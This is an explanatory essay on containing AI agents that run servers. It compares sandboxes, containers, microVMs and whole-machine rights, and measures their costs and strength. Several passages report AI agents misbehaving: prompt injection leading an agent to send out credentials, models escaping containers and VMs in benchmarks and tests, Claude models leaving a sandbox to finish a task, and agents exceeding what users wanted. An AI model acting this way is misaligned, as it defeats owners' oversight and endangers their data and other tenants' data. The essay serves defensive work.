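# Sandboxes or whole machines for AI operators: how containment depends on who shares the machine

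## What it means to contain an AI operator

An AI operator is an AI agent that runs a computer. It executes commands, installs software and keeps services running, mostly without a person at the keyboard. Suppose a small publisher asks one to put its catalogue on the web and maintain the site. The agent has to install a web server and a database, write their configuration files, create a database account, and open the machine to incoming traffic. It has to get a certificate so that browsers can connect over encryption, and renew it before it expires. It also has to register the site as a system service so that it starts again after a reboot. For as long as the site is up, the agent has to install security updates, keep log files from filling the disk, and restart processes that crash, whatever the hour.

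An ordinary user account on a Linux server cannot do most of this. Installing system packages, editing system settings and restarting system services normally require administrator rights (on Linux, the account named root). The agent also has to connect to the servers that distribute software and to the authority that issues the certificate, and it may need a password for the company that manages the publisher's domain name. The job requires these powers, but the agent could break something by using any of them badly. Containing an AI operator means limiting that damage while leaving the agent able to work.

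*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model, which "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A surrounding program, the runtime, gives the model the task and some context, and the model outputs a command. The runtime executes the command, adds the result to the text the model will read next, and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or a step limit stops it. A message can start the loop, or a timer can, as when an agent does maintenance. Nobody writes the commands beforehand, so a reviewer can't read them in advance to know what the agent will do, as they could with an installation script. The commands depend on everything the model has read along the way, including error messages and log entries.

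### Owners, tenants and blast radius

The agent's owner is the person or organisation the agent works for, in this case the publisher. (Some product documents call the owner the "operator" instead.) A tenant is a party whose data or work is on a machine and who has not agreed to trust the others there. The server has one tenant if it holds only the publisher's catalogue, and two if a law firm also keeps its files there. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, a guide for people who share groups of machines, says that "tenant" has no single definition, since it can mean a team inside a company or one of the company's paying customers. Teams usually trust each other somewhat, so whether payroll and marketing count as one tenant or two depends on what they have agreed to let each other see.

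A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. Whole-machine access means administrator rights over a complete operating system, on either a physical or a simulated computer. An agent can have whole-machine access inside a sandbox, though people tend to speak of the two as opposites. In that case, the simulated computer is the sandbox and the agent is its administrator.

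A failure's blast radius is the most damage it could do, given what the agent can reach. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's maker, Anthropic, divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could cause. The company says training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible harm grows with every new permission. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have refused a year earlier.

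An owner can try to limit the damage by having a person approve each command the agent proposes. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved roughly 93% of such requests, and that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. Approval suits a server even less, because the agent is there so that nobody has to be awake when a process stops. Containment limits what the agent can do, regardless of what it tries or whether anyone is watching.

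How small the blast radius has to be depends on the threat model, a statement of what to protect, from whom, and which parts are trusted. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a threat model for agents that administer clusters, which are groups of machines under common management. It covers the protection of running services, credentials, confidential data in logs, the agent's memory and the audit trail. The trusted parts include the kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls hardware, memory and files, and the control plane, the systems that create, configure, permit and delete machines. The model and everything it reads or writes are untrusted. The paper assumes that an attacker who has slipped in one instruction chooses every later command. This assumption is severe, but it has the merit of producing a design that does not depend on how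 well the model behaves. The paper includes no measurements of how its defences perform.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, uses a different threat model. Its *Security trust model* treats the owner and anyone who can edit the agent's configuration as trusted. A hidden instruction that fools the model counts as a vulnerability only if it also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. If a planted sentence leads the agent to delete the publisher's catalogue, that is a breach under Podala Narasimha's threat model. Under OpenClaw's, if the agent had permission to delete files, the software worked as designed and the owner gave it too much access. The document tells owners to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model, but leaves them largely responsible for limiting the consequences.

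### Two separate choices

An agent's boundary is the mechanism that separates its environment from everything else. How strong to make that boundary is a separate choice from how much the agent may do inside it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, lists the two as separate principles: a security boundary keeps components with different levels of trust apart, while least privilege restricts the agent to the capabilities its task requires. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, divides the research in a similar way. It puts systems that confine what an agent's actions can affect in their own category, isolation, and treats access control as a separate strand.

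An owner has to decide on sandboxing and permissions separately, because a sandbox doesn't stop the agent from ruining whatever is inside it, and a permission setting doesn't contain a command once someone has approved it. Not everyone makes this distinction. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes both a fresh cloud sandbox for each task and a scale of permission settings, from full autonomy to approval of every step, as isolation "at different granularities".

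Four common arrangements show how far the choices can come apart.

| Arrangement | Rights inside the boundary | Strength of the boundary | What a bad command can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted container | Very few | Moderate | A read-only copy of some files, and the addresses the owner allows |
| Administrator account in a disposable virtual machine | All | Strong | That virtual machine, and whatever networks and passwords the owner lets in |
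| Agent running as the user on a laptop | Those of the user | Close to none | The user's files, and every system the user can log in to |
| Administrator account on a shared server | All | None between the agent and the other tenants | Everyone's data |

A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. In Anthropic's example of a strict container, the agent runs as an ordinary user with no special kernel privileges, cannot write to the system disk, and is limited to 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. It can read but not change the code it analyses, and its scratch space disappears when the container stops. It can reach external networks only through a proxy, a relay program on the host that controls which addresses the agent may contact and can add passwords to requests so that the agent never holds them. An agent in such a container could check the publisher's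 website code for mistakes but could not install the web server.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that provides stronger isolation mainly because it has its own kernel. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* shows how to run Claude Code in a microVM, a stripped-down VM that starts in hundreds of milliseconds. This microVM always boots as root, and the article's instructions include switching to a less privileged account before starting the agent. The publisher could reasonably skip that step, because the agent can install anything inside the VM, and if it breaks the system, the owner can delete the VM and start another. This works only while the VM is disposable. If the only copy of the catalogue is inside the VM, the boundary doesn't protect it from the agent.

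An agent on a laptop has fewer formal rights than one with root in a throwaway VM but can do far more harm, so formal rights alone are a poor way to rank the danger. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval, because its design assumes that one trusted person is in charge. *SideKernel*, a paper on microVM sandboxes for coding agents, reports that most users of these agents run no sandbox, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. An ordinary account on a work machine holds unpublished manuscripts, email and saved logins, and often gives access to other systems. Fedora Magazine warns that agents are very good at using the access a user already has to get from a work machine into the company's live servers.

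An administrator of a shared server can bypass whatever separates its tenants. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, a host administrator can read the data in tenants' containers, see passwords in their settings, replace their software, or enter the containers directly. The document was written with a human administrator in mind, but an agent with the same account has the same powers. Tenants such as the law firm therefore have to trust the agent, whether or not anyone asked them.

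Two axes simplify matters a little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs agents to test them for dangerous abilities, uses three. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* grades isolation by tooling (which tools the model may use), host (whether it can reach the machine underneath) and network (what it can contact outside). Tooling corresponds roughly to rights inside the boundary, while host and network are two parts of the boundary itself. For example, a VM that holds the password to the publisher's bank account is well isolated from the physical machine but not at all from the bank. The owner therefore has to decide separately how to control egress, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, and which passwords to hand over.

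The axes also interact, because a limit enforced inside the agent's environment holds only while the agent lacks the rights to remove it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a VM with six main isolation mechanisms. According to Anthropic, two of them sit outside the VM's kernel and would still hold if the agent became root inside. The other four depend on that kernel, and the company deliberately keeps them minimal because the outer layers provide most of the protection. An owner who grants an agent root should therefore count only the limits enforced from outside its environment.

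### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks into three sources. The first is user misuse, which can be careless or malicious. For example, the publisher's web editor might tell the agent to skip a check that annoys her, or paste in a destructive command she does not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, where the model takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. It thinks better models do not necessarily reduce this risk, because they make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

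Outside attackers are the third source. They can use conventional attacks on the agent's software, or they can use prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its owner. A web service is particularly exposed to prompt injection because strangers send it requests all day, and these end up in the logs the agent reads to do its job. On a benchmark that Anthropic cites, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts and the ability to adapt. The second figure is probably more relevant for a site that stays up for years.

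Plain error, with no adversary involved, belongs beside these three. Anthropic's account includes it under model misbehaviour, but Podala Narasimha rightly lists "benign failure" separately. A model may misread the situation, invent a fact, or get caught in a loop in which each repair triggers the next. It may mistake the live database for the test one and empty it. Even a modest boundary will usually hold because nobody is looking for a weakness in it, and a backup that the agent cannot touch may matter more than a stronger boundary. In August 2025 AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its primary current concern in testing agents, ahead of deliberate attempts to break out.

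The categories overlap in real incidents. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. An outsider wrote the instruction, a careless user delivered it, and the model did what the user appeared to want. Limits on file access and outbound network traffic apply regardless of which of the three was to blame.

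### Tenancy at several layers

A machine has layers, and different parties can share each one, so "Who else uses this machine?" can have more than one answer. The publisher rents a VM from a cloud company and puts one agent in it. Nobody else has an account there or gives the agent orders, so the deployment is single-tenant at the agent and operating system layers. But according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*, VMs rented from Amazon's cloud run by default on physical machines that several accounts might share. The publisher therefore relies on the hypervisor, the software that runs several VMs on one physical host, to keep other customers out of its catalogue and its agent out of their data.

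A customer can ask for its own hardware. The dedicated hosts in AWS's *Host and Instance Features* are whole physical servers for one customer, who can see and control how VMs are placed on them. The customer no longer shares the physical server with strangers, but any other shared layers remain shared. Similarly, customers with separate machines in a shared cluster still share the control plane, the service that manages everyone's workloads, according to the Kubernetes documentation. This layer is easy to forget because no tenant's files are visibly stored there.

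The layer closest to the user is the agent itself. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Its hosting guide prescribes a separate copy of the whole system for each tenant and lists three ways to isolate each copy, from weakest to strongest: a hardened container, a VM and a separate physical machine. None of them changes who shares the agent inside. The United Nations University encountered the same limit when it adapted OpenClaw for a whole organisation. Its *Multi-User OpenClaw* calls the single-user design correct for an assistant on one's own machine but a security failure at organisational scale.

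So the publisher could buy a server, keep it locked on its own premises, and still run a multi-tenant system. This would happen if two rival authors could send requests to the same agent, and each had a manuscript on the disk that the other wanted to read.

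## What separates one environment from another, and what it costs

Suppose the publisher's agent saves a new page of the catalogue. Its program cannot write to a disk directly, so it sends a kernel a request, known as a system call. The kernel finds where the file belongs, holds the new text briefly in a memory cache, and then has a driver store it on the disk. A boundary usually allows this write, but it changes how many of these components the agent shares with other people's programs. A serious fault in a shared component can expose everyone who depends on it.

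*SideKernel* sorts boundaries into those that share the host's kernel, those that give each workload its own kernel, and those that a programming language enforces inside a single program. The third kind does not suit an AI operator. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, rejected it for Amazon's cloud because customers there run whatever programs they like, and an agent that has to install a web server and a database also needs to run arbitrary programs.

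### Boundaries that share the host's kernel

An operating-system process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel applies to one program and anything that program starts. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, the rules let the agent read files and write inside the project folder but deny it network access by default. The agent seldom has to ask permission within those limits, and prompts fell by 84%. When the agent saves a file, which is often the user's only copy, the kernel checks the rules and then treats the write like any other program's.

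A container adds a private view of the machine, which Linux builds from several kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own list of users, processes and network connections. Control groups cap the memory and processor time the group can use, and a filter called seccomp blocks system calls the container should not need. A write from a container passes the filter and then enters the same kernel as writes from outside the container. It usually goes to a layered file system, which keeps the container's changes on top of a read-only image.

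Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important part of a container's security, but it is awkward for an AI operator. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while earlier research they cite found that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. If the owner blocks many of these calls, some of the software the agent has to install will break, but blocking only a few leaves most of the shared kernel within the agent's reach.

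gVisor, which Google makes, deals with this by putting a second kernel in front of the host's. This kernel is an ordinary program, which is why people call it a user-space kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. Sentry answers most system calls itself, and Gofer passes file requests on to the host. The catalogue page therefore goes from the agent's program to Sentry, then to Gofer, and only then to the host's kernel. Because the host still handles some system calls, the paper ranks gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small VM.

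The ranking by strength is inexact at this end. *SideKernel* accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares with containers, because the answer depends on the threat model. A process sandbox with strict rules could easily protect more than a container with the whole disk mounted inside it.

### Boundaries with a separate kernel

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand. In a Firecracker microVM, the agent's write goes to the guest kernel, which runs inside the VM and has its own file system and cache. The guest kernel sends blocks of data to a virtual disk. On the host, a small program called the virtual machine monitor receives these blocks and stores them through the host's kernel. The agent's system calls go no further than the guest kernel, so an owner can leave all of them available. The designers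 passed blocks instead of files because file systems are large and complex, and they wanted to keep the host's file system out of the guest's reach. Each microVM has its own monitor process, which a wrapper limits to 24 system calls and 30 device commands in case code inside the VM takes control of it.

A microVM can also keep an agent's writes away from the owner's files. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents in which anything the agent saves outside its project folder stays in memory and disappears with the VM. Files saved inside the folder go to a separate virtual disk, and they reach the owner's copy only as proposed changes, after a program outside the VM has decided on each file. This suits a job that ends with finished code, but it would not work for the publisher's live database, which has to keep every order as it arrives.

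A full VM uses the same path with a much larger monitor. QEMU, a common monitor on Linux, emulates more than 40 kinds of device and had over 1.4 million lines of code in 2020, compared with about 50,000 for Firecracker. The extra code lets it run software that Firecracker cannot, such as Windows, Android or a graphical desktop. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic chose full VMs on Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors.

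On a dedicated host, no other tenant shares the machine the agent writes to. If the agent runs directly on the hardware, the customer has sole use of the machine's single kernel and disk. The provider may still attach storage over a shared network.

| Boundary | Separate for each agent, on the way to the disk | Shared with other programs or tenants on the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The agent's program | Host kernel, file system, cache, driver, disk, and often the files themselves |
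| Container | The program and its view of the files | Host kernel, its file-system code, cache, driver, disk |
| gVisor | The program, Sentry and Gofer | Host kernel (though the agent can reach less of it), cache, driver, disk |
| MicroVM | The program, guest kernel, guest file system and cache, small monitor | Host kernel with its hypervisor functions, host cache, driver, disk |
| Full VM | The program, guest kernel, guest file system and cache, large monitor | Host kernel or hypervisor, host cache, driver, disk |
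| Dedicated host | Everything inside the machine | Possibly network storage |

### Start-up time

Published start-up times for the same software can differ by a factor of twenty because researchers stop timing at different points. Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM boots in less than 125 milliseconds, measured up to when the kernel started its first program. They ran it on a server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory, and gave each VM one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory, a minimal kernel and no network. A standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds, and a network connection added about 20.

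*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the time from starting the VM to having a container running in it. Firecracker took 2.4 seconds and Kata Containers 1.9, while Docker, the most common container software, took 0.57 and gVisor 0.68. The paper promotes a competing product, Edera, so its choice of tests deserves some caution. Still, these figures are a better guide than the 2020 one to how long an agent will wait for a usable environment.

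Process sandboxes are faster. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents one for code that agents write, sets a target of under 10 milliseconds and argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for Python code that runs for 50 milliseconds. Isolation may account for little of a container's startup delay. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites earlier work in which the kernel's isolation features added very little delay, so the container image and surrounding software are more likely causes.

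For microVMs, the usual remedy is a snapshot, a saved copy of a VM that has already booted. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that providers restore snapshots because a new microVM needs its own virtual processors, disk and network card, and can't take them from one that is already running. According to Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, a snapshot shared between customers must not contain any customer's code or any state which that code has influenced, and each copy must renew its source of random numbers.

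A provider can also keep some VMs running in advance. The number it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time each VM takes to start. Agache and colleagues calculate that one spare VM is enough for Lambda at 8 requests a second if each VM takes 0.125 seconds to start. If each took the 2.4 seconds that *Goldilocks Isolation* measured, the provider would need about 19 for the same traffic.

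This matters little to the publisher, whose server might reboot once a month, but a great deal to companies that train agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese AI developer's platform on which one training job can request 32,000 sandboxes at once.

### Speed once it is running

Isolation at any level slows pure computation only slightly. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier comparisons, predicts that containers will run close to full speed and that VMs will run slightly slower, by an amount that depends on the work. It also says that a fair comparison needs identical hardware, equal shares of processor and memory, and a record of software versions. Many published figures come from different machines and years, so they are more useful for showing where overhead arises than for predicting its size on a particular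 server.

The differences are larger for disk and network work. On the 2020 test server, the physical disks could perform over 340,000 small random reads a second, but a Firecracker VM managed about 13,000. A single small read took only 49 microseconds longer than without a VM. Firecracker's total was low because it handled one request at a time, which its designers expected to fix. QEMU did better despite its size, and nearly matched the physical disk on large blocks. Network traffic ran at about 15 gigabits a second in Firecracker, between 19 and 30 in QEMU, and about 44 on the host itself. Amazon had not found that Firecracker's network speed limited its customers, and a publisher's website would need far less.

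The 2020 version of Firecracker wrote quickly, but it confirmed writes without making sure that the data had reached the disk. A power cut could therefore have lost orders that the publisher's database had recorded as saved. That risk would have mattered far more to the publisher than slow reads, though a table of speeds would have shown the missing check as an advantage. The designers planned to fix this flaw too.

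Containers can be slow as well. *Performance Characterization of Containers in Edge Computing* (2025) tested LXD, another kind of container software, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer. Creating a large batch of files took 350 seconds in the container and 50 outside it, and work in memory took 10–20% longer. A program can therefore share the host's kernel and still lose most of its disk speed, probably because of the storage layer that the container adds. However, this test used one storage set-up on a tiny machine, so it is a poor guide to how a server would perform.

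How much gVisor slows a program depends on how often the program calls the kernel. A program that mostly calculates makes few system calls, but build tools make many because they open thousands of files. *Sandlock* reports that build tools run slower and have compatibility problems under gVisor. *Goldilocks Isolation* found that copying data in memory was noticeably slower in gVisor and Firecracker than in the other systems it tested. An AI operator constantly installs and builds packages, so its owner should test those tasks before choosing gVisor.

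### Memory, and how many fit on one host

A provider wants to fit as many environments as possible on each host, and memory usually sets the limit. Agache and colleagues measured how much memory each virtual machine monitor used beyond what they had given the VM, and found about 3 MB for Firecracker and about 131 MB for QEMU. QEMU's overhead would roughly double the memory needed for a 128 MB Lambda function, but would add only about 3% for an agent with a 4 GB server.

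The guest kernel also uses part of the VM's memory allowance. Containers don't have this overhead, which is one reason more of them fit on a machine. On DeepSeek's platform, one machine can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. A typical machine has roughly 190 processor cores and 1.6 TB of memory, judging from the totals for a group of nearly 160 machines. That works out to about 0.5 GB of memory per container and 2 GB per microVM. The gap reflects more than isolation overhead, because DeepSeek uses microVMs for different work, such as security tasks and operating a desktop, which may need more memory anyway.

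Seventeen containers can share one core because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model to produce the next command, but they still occupy memory while they wait. *TideSand* (2026) recorded this pattern on two agent tasks. Memory makes up about 40% of the purchase cost of Amazon's servers, so Agache and colleagues estimate that an idle environment should cost about 40% as much as a busy one. Someone therefore has to pay for the memory of an AI operator that watches a website, even though it is idle for most of the day.

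A host also has less usable capacity when different customers share it. According to Segarra and colleagues, a provider cannot let different customers share identical pages of memory or run them on two halves of the same processor core, because one might infer the other's data from tiny differences in timing. Amazon turns off the feature that splits its cores in two. A later section covers the likely losses to neighbours.

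One way to save memory is to give each customer a VM and run that customer's programs in containers inside it, so that only people who already trust each other share a kernel. Lambda worked like this until 2018. Choosing the VM's size is difficult. A large VM wastes memory when the customer has few requests, while enlarging a small one as requests arrive added over 80 milliseconds of delay in Segarra and colleagues' tests. Their system, Nanvix, splits the guest operating system in two and lets one customer's programs share the larger half. They report 30–50% more sandboxes per gigabyte than systems that rely on snapshots, and estimate that a recorded workload of short cloud functions would need 20 to 100 times fewer servers. These results come from the system's designers. Programs written in languages such as C or Rust have to be recompiled for Nanvix, so an agent that installs ordinary Linux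 packages could not switch to it without changes.

A dedicated host loses this kind of saving because one customer pays for the whole machine, including hours when the agent is idle, although that customer may fill it with its own agents. Several products instead use a dedicated VM on shared hardware, as a later section describes.

### How well the boundaries hold

Most providers have decided that different customers should not share a kernel. *Tide* (2026) notes that platforms hosting agents for many tenants, such as E2B and Amazon's AgentCore, give every agent its own microVM because they need a stronger boundary than a container. *Aquifer* explains that one weakness in a shared kernel can compromise every tenant on the server. These arguments are based on design, and until 2026 there was little direct evidence of how well the boundaries hold when an AI agent tries to escape.

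SandboxEscapeBench, a test from the University of Oxford and AISI, measures how well models can escape containers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built 18 tasks that each put a model in a container with a planted weakness and told it to read a file on the host. The container ran inside a VM, so a model that escaped the container was still confined. In the first results, from March 2026, the leading models usually succeeded when the weakness was a common configuration mistake. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty. No model solved a task at the two hardest levels, and Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported the kernel-level cases as unsolved.

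That result held for about two months, until an updated version of the paper reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, compared with 2.5 million in the original runs, so longer attempts may explain some of the improvement. An owner should assume that a leading model can escape a container with a known weakness.

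These tests don't measure how many real containers have such a weakness. Marchand and colleagues planted every weakness, all were already public, and nobody was watching for an attack. But the simpler mistakes resemble ones that developers make when they set up an agent in a hurry. Models also got out by four routes that the designers, who build sandboxes professionally, had not intended. The researchers advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it.

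A hypervisor may not be enough either. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits describes telling GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI security model, to break out of an ordinary QEMU virtual machine. The engineer counted three escapes, although the first only crashed the host. The third came after the VM software was updated to the newest version. Against Firecracker, the agent again crashed the host but did not escape in the time it had. Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf VM can no longer contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

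The test ran on one person's workstation with an older version of Linux, and the tester had ordered the agent to escape and let it work for hours. The agent's controlling program also ran on the workstation, outside the VM, which a careful owner would avoid. The experiment shows that such an escape is possible, but it gives no estimate of how often an agent with an ordinary job would attempt one, or succeed on a well-maintained server. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted the conclusion under the words "It won't work", but he added no test of his own, and the verdict is too broad because Firecracker contained the agent.

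The crashes deserve more attention than they have had. A crash that would make one person restart a workstation stops every tenant's VM on a shared host, whether or not the agent ever reads their data.

Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a clean environment each time. An operator that looks after a website for years can still follow this advice, because the environment need not last as long as the job. Lambda replaces each of its microVMs after 12 hours at most. The publisher could keep the catalogue on a separate disk and rebuild the agent's VM every week.

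Anthropic, by contrast, says that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. Claude Cowork's VM worked as intended, but a user's files could still reach an outsider's account through a connection that the proxy allowed. Three weaknesses that outsiders reported in Claude Code by January 2026 were also in Anthropic's own code. The company had expected this kind of failure and focused its reviews on the newer components around gVisor, because skilled attackers had been testing gVisor itself for years.

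Anthropic is describing its own products and can count only the failures it knows about. But its record is closer to the publisher's situation than the Trail of Bits experiment is, because it comes from agents doing ordinary work. The two accounts are compatible, since a standard boundary can hold through years of normal use and still fail against a skilled agent told to attack it. Custom code tends to fail sooner because fewer people have examined it and because owners usually write it for the places where data has to cross the boundary. Ghosh's Tracekit Box uses Firecracker for isolation and adds about 25,600 lines of new code to control what goes in and out. Ghosh found and fixed nine faults by testing parts of that code with large amounts of malformed input.

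Moving from a container to a microVM would be a sensible improvement for the publisher and would add only a few seconds and some memory use, but it would not protect against a careless rule in the proxy. If there is time to review only one component by hand, it should be the one the publisher or the agent wrote last month.

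## Why an agent is given the whole machine

An owner who trusts the boundary around an agent can afford to be generous with rights inside it. The case for going all the way, to administrator rights over a complete operating system, runs as follows:

1. Useful work on a computer needs actions that nobody can list in advance.
2. Each restriction blocks some of those actions or makes the agent stop and ask a person.
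3. People who get many such requests stop reading them.
4. An agent with broad rights inside a firm boundary can therefore get more done, and do less harm, than one with narrow rights and a long list of exceptions.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents or the machines agents run on, so it deserves somewhat less weight. The conclusion also depends on what the owner keeps inside the boundary.

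### Work that nobody can list in advance

If the publisher tried to list every command its agent is allowed to run, the list would include installing the web server. It would probably omit installing the packages the web server depends on, and it would certainly omit the commands needed to fix errors that haven't happened yet.

Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes how a writer used Claude Code to move a blog of 146 posts and 6,024 images to new publishing software. Although the writer had spent hours preparing instructions about how the site worked, the agent went through several rounds of repairing errors that its previous repairs had caused. When the writer later built the site inside a VM, the build reported a failure because one component was written for computers that handle memory in 4 KB blocks, while the VM used 16 KB blocks. Finding the cause took half an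 hour, and nobody writing a sensible list of permitted commands would have anticipated the problem.

Many services come packaged as containers, so an agent that sets them up needs a Docker Engine, the background program that builds and runs containers. According to Docker, an ordinary container can't safely hold an agent that needs its own engine. The usual workarounds either weaken the container's isolation or add a layer complicated enough to have its own weaknesses.

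### What restrictions cost

The code editor Zed has a typical narrow sandbox. By default, its agent can't write outside the project's folders, change the project's stored history, or make network requests. An agent can rewrite a web page within these limits but can't download a missing package. Cursor, which makes another code editor, reports that its sandboxed agents ask for approval most often to access the internet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

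The clearest measurements of lost task success concern limits on memory and processor time, not permissions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the amount recommended for its task, and the loosest had no cap. The model solved 6 percentage points more of the tasks with no cap than under the strictest setting.

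Tripling the recommended amounts cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but any change in the score was small enough to be chance, since most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now install large packages and run memory-intensive tests. On one statistics task, some models began by installing the usual Python packages for data science and, under tight limits, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others did the mathematics with Python's built-in tools instead.

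The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Giving agents five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, over ten attempts at each of 227 problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores on a version of this test vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run a researcher picks. Anthropic's figure is steadier than a single-run score because it draws on ten attempts per problem, but the difference is still small. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set resource limits high enough not to affect scores.

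An owner can cap an agent's memory at a comfortable level and lose very little, because an agent that runs short can look for a method that uses less. Restricting permissions probably limits the agent more, because without administrator rights it has no legitimate way to install a system service.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier figure was about 93%. A high rate is weak evidence that users approve without reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but people also seem to read a request more carefully when it is rare and describes something substantial.

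Anthropic also directly tested people's attention to approval requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing human approval with its own automated check. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

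Users also respond to the interruptions by writing exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. An agent that starts with narrow rights can therefore end up with the user's full rights on the user's own machine, with no boundary around it. An owner comparing the two designs should consider how people use them after six months.

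An operating-system sandbox removes many permission requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction among the company's own staff, which would cut a session's 50 requests to 8. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than others. The figures aren't directly comparable because Cursor counts stops and Anthropic counts requests. Each company is also describing its own product. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose a sandbox over "extremely granular allowlist functionality", meaning more detailed lists of approved commands.

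People may still make bad decisions about the 8 requests that remain. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. Most of the added safety comes from the sandbox's own limits, not from people's review of those requests.

### An automated approver

Software can also approve the agent's commands, which weakens the claim that every restriction must either block the agent or interrupt a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges commands before they run, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

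The approver still makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it could take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

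Auto mode can also stop working on an unattended server. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands the decision to a person, and if no person is there, the program stops. If this happened to the publisher's agent at 3 a.m., the repair would have to wait until morning. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. An automated approver is worth having inside a boundary, but an 11% or 17% miss rate is too high for it to replace the boundary.

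### Administrator rights inside a microVM

Docker's *Security model* describes Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in its own microVM on the developer's computer. The agent can run any program there with administrator rights, install packages, and build and run containers with its own Docker Engine, which has no connection to the host's. If the agent runs a command to delete every container, only those inside the VM are deleted. The same command on the host could remove the developer's other projects.

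The owner decides what crosses the boundary. They can let the agent edit the project folder directly, or give it a read-only view and a private copy to work on. A proxy on the host handles passwords and outgoing connections, as in Anthropic's strict container. Damage can still pass through a shared folder or a permitted connection.

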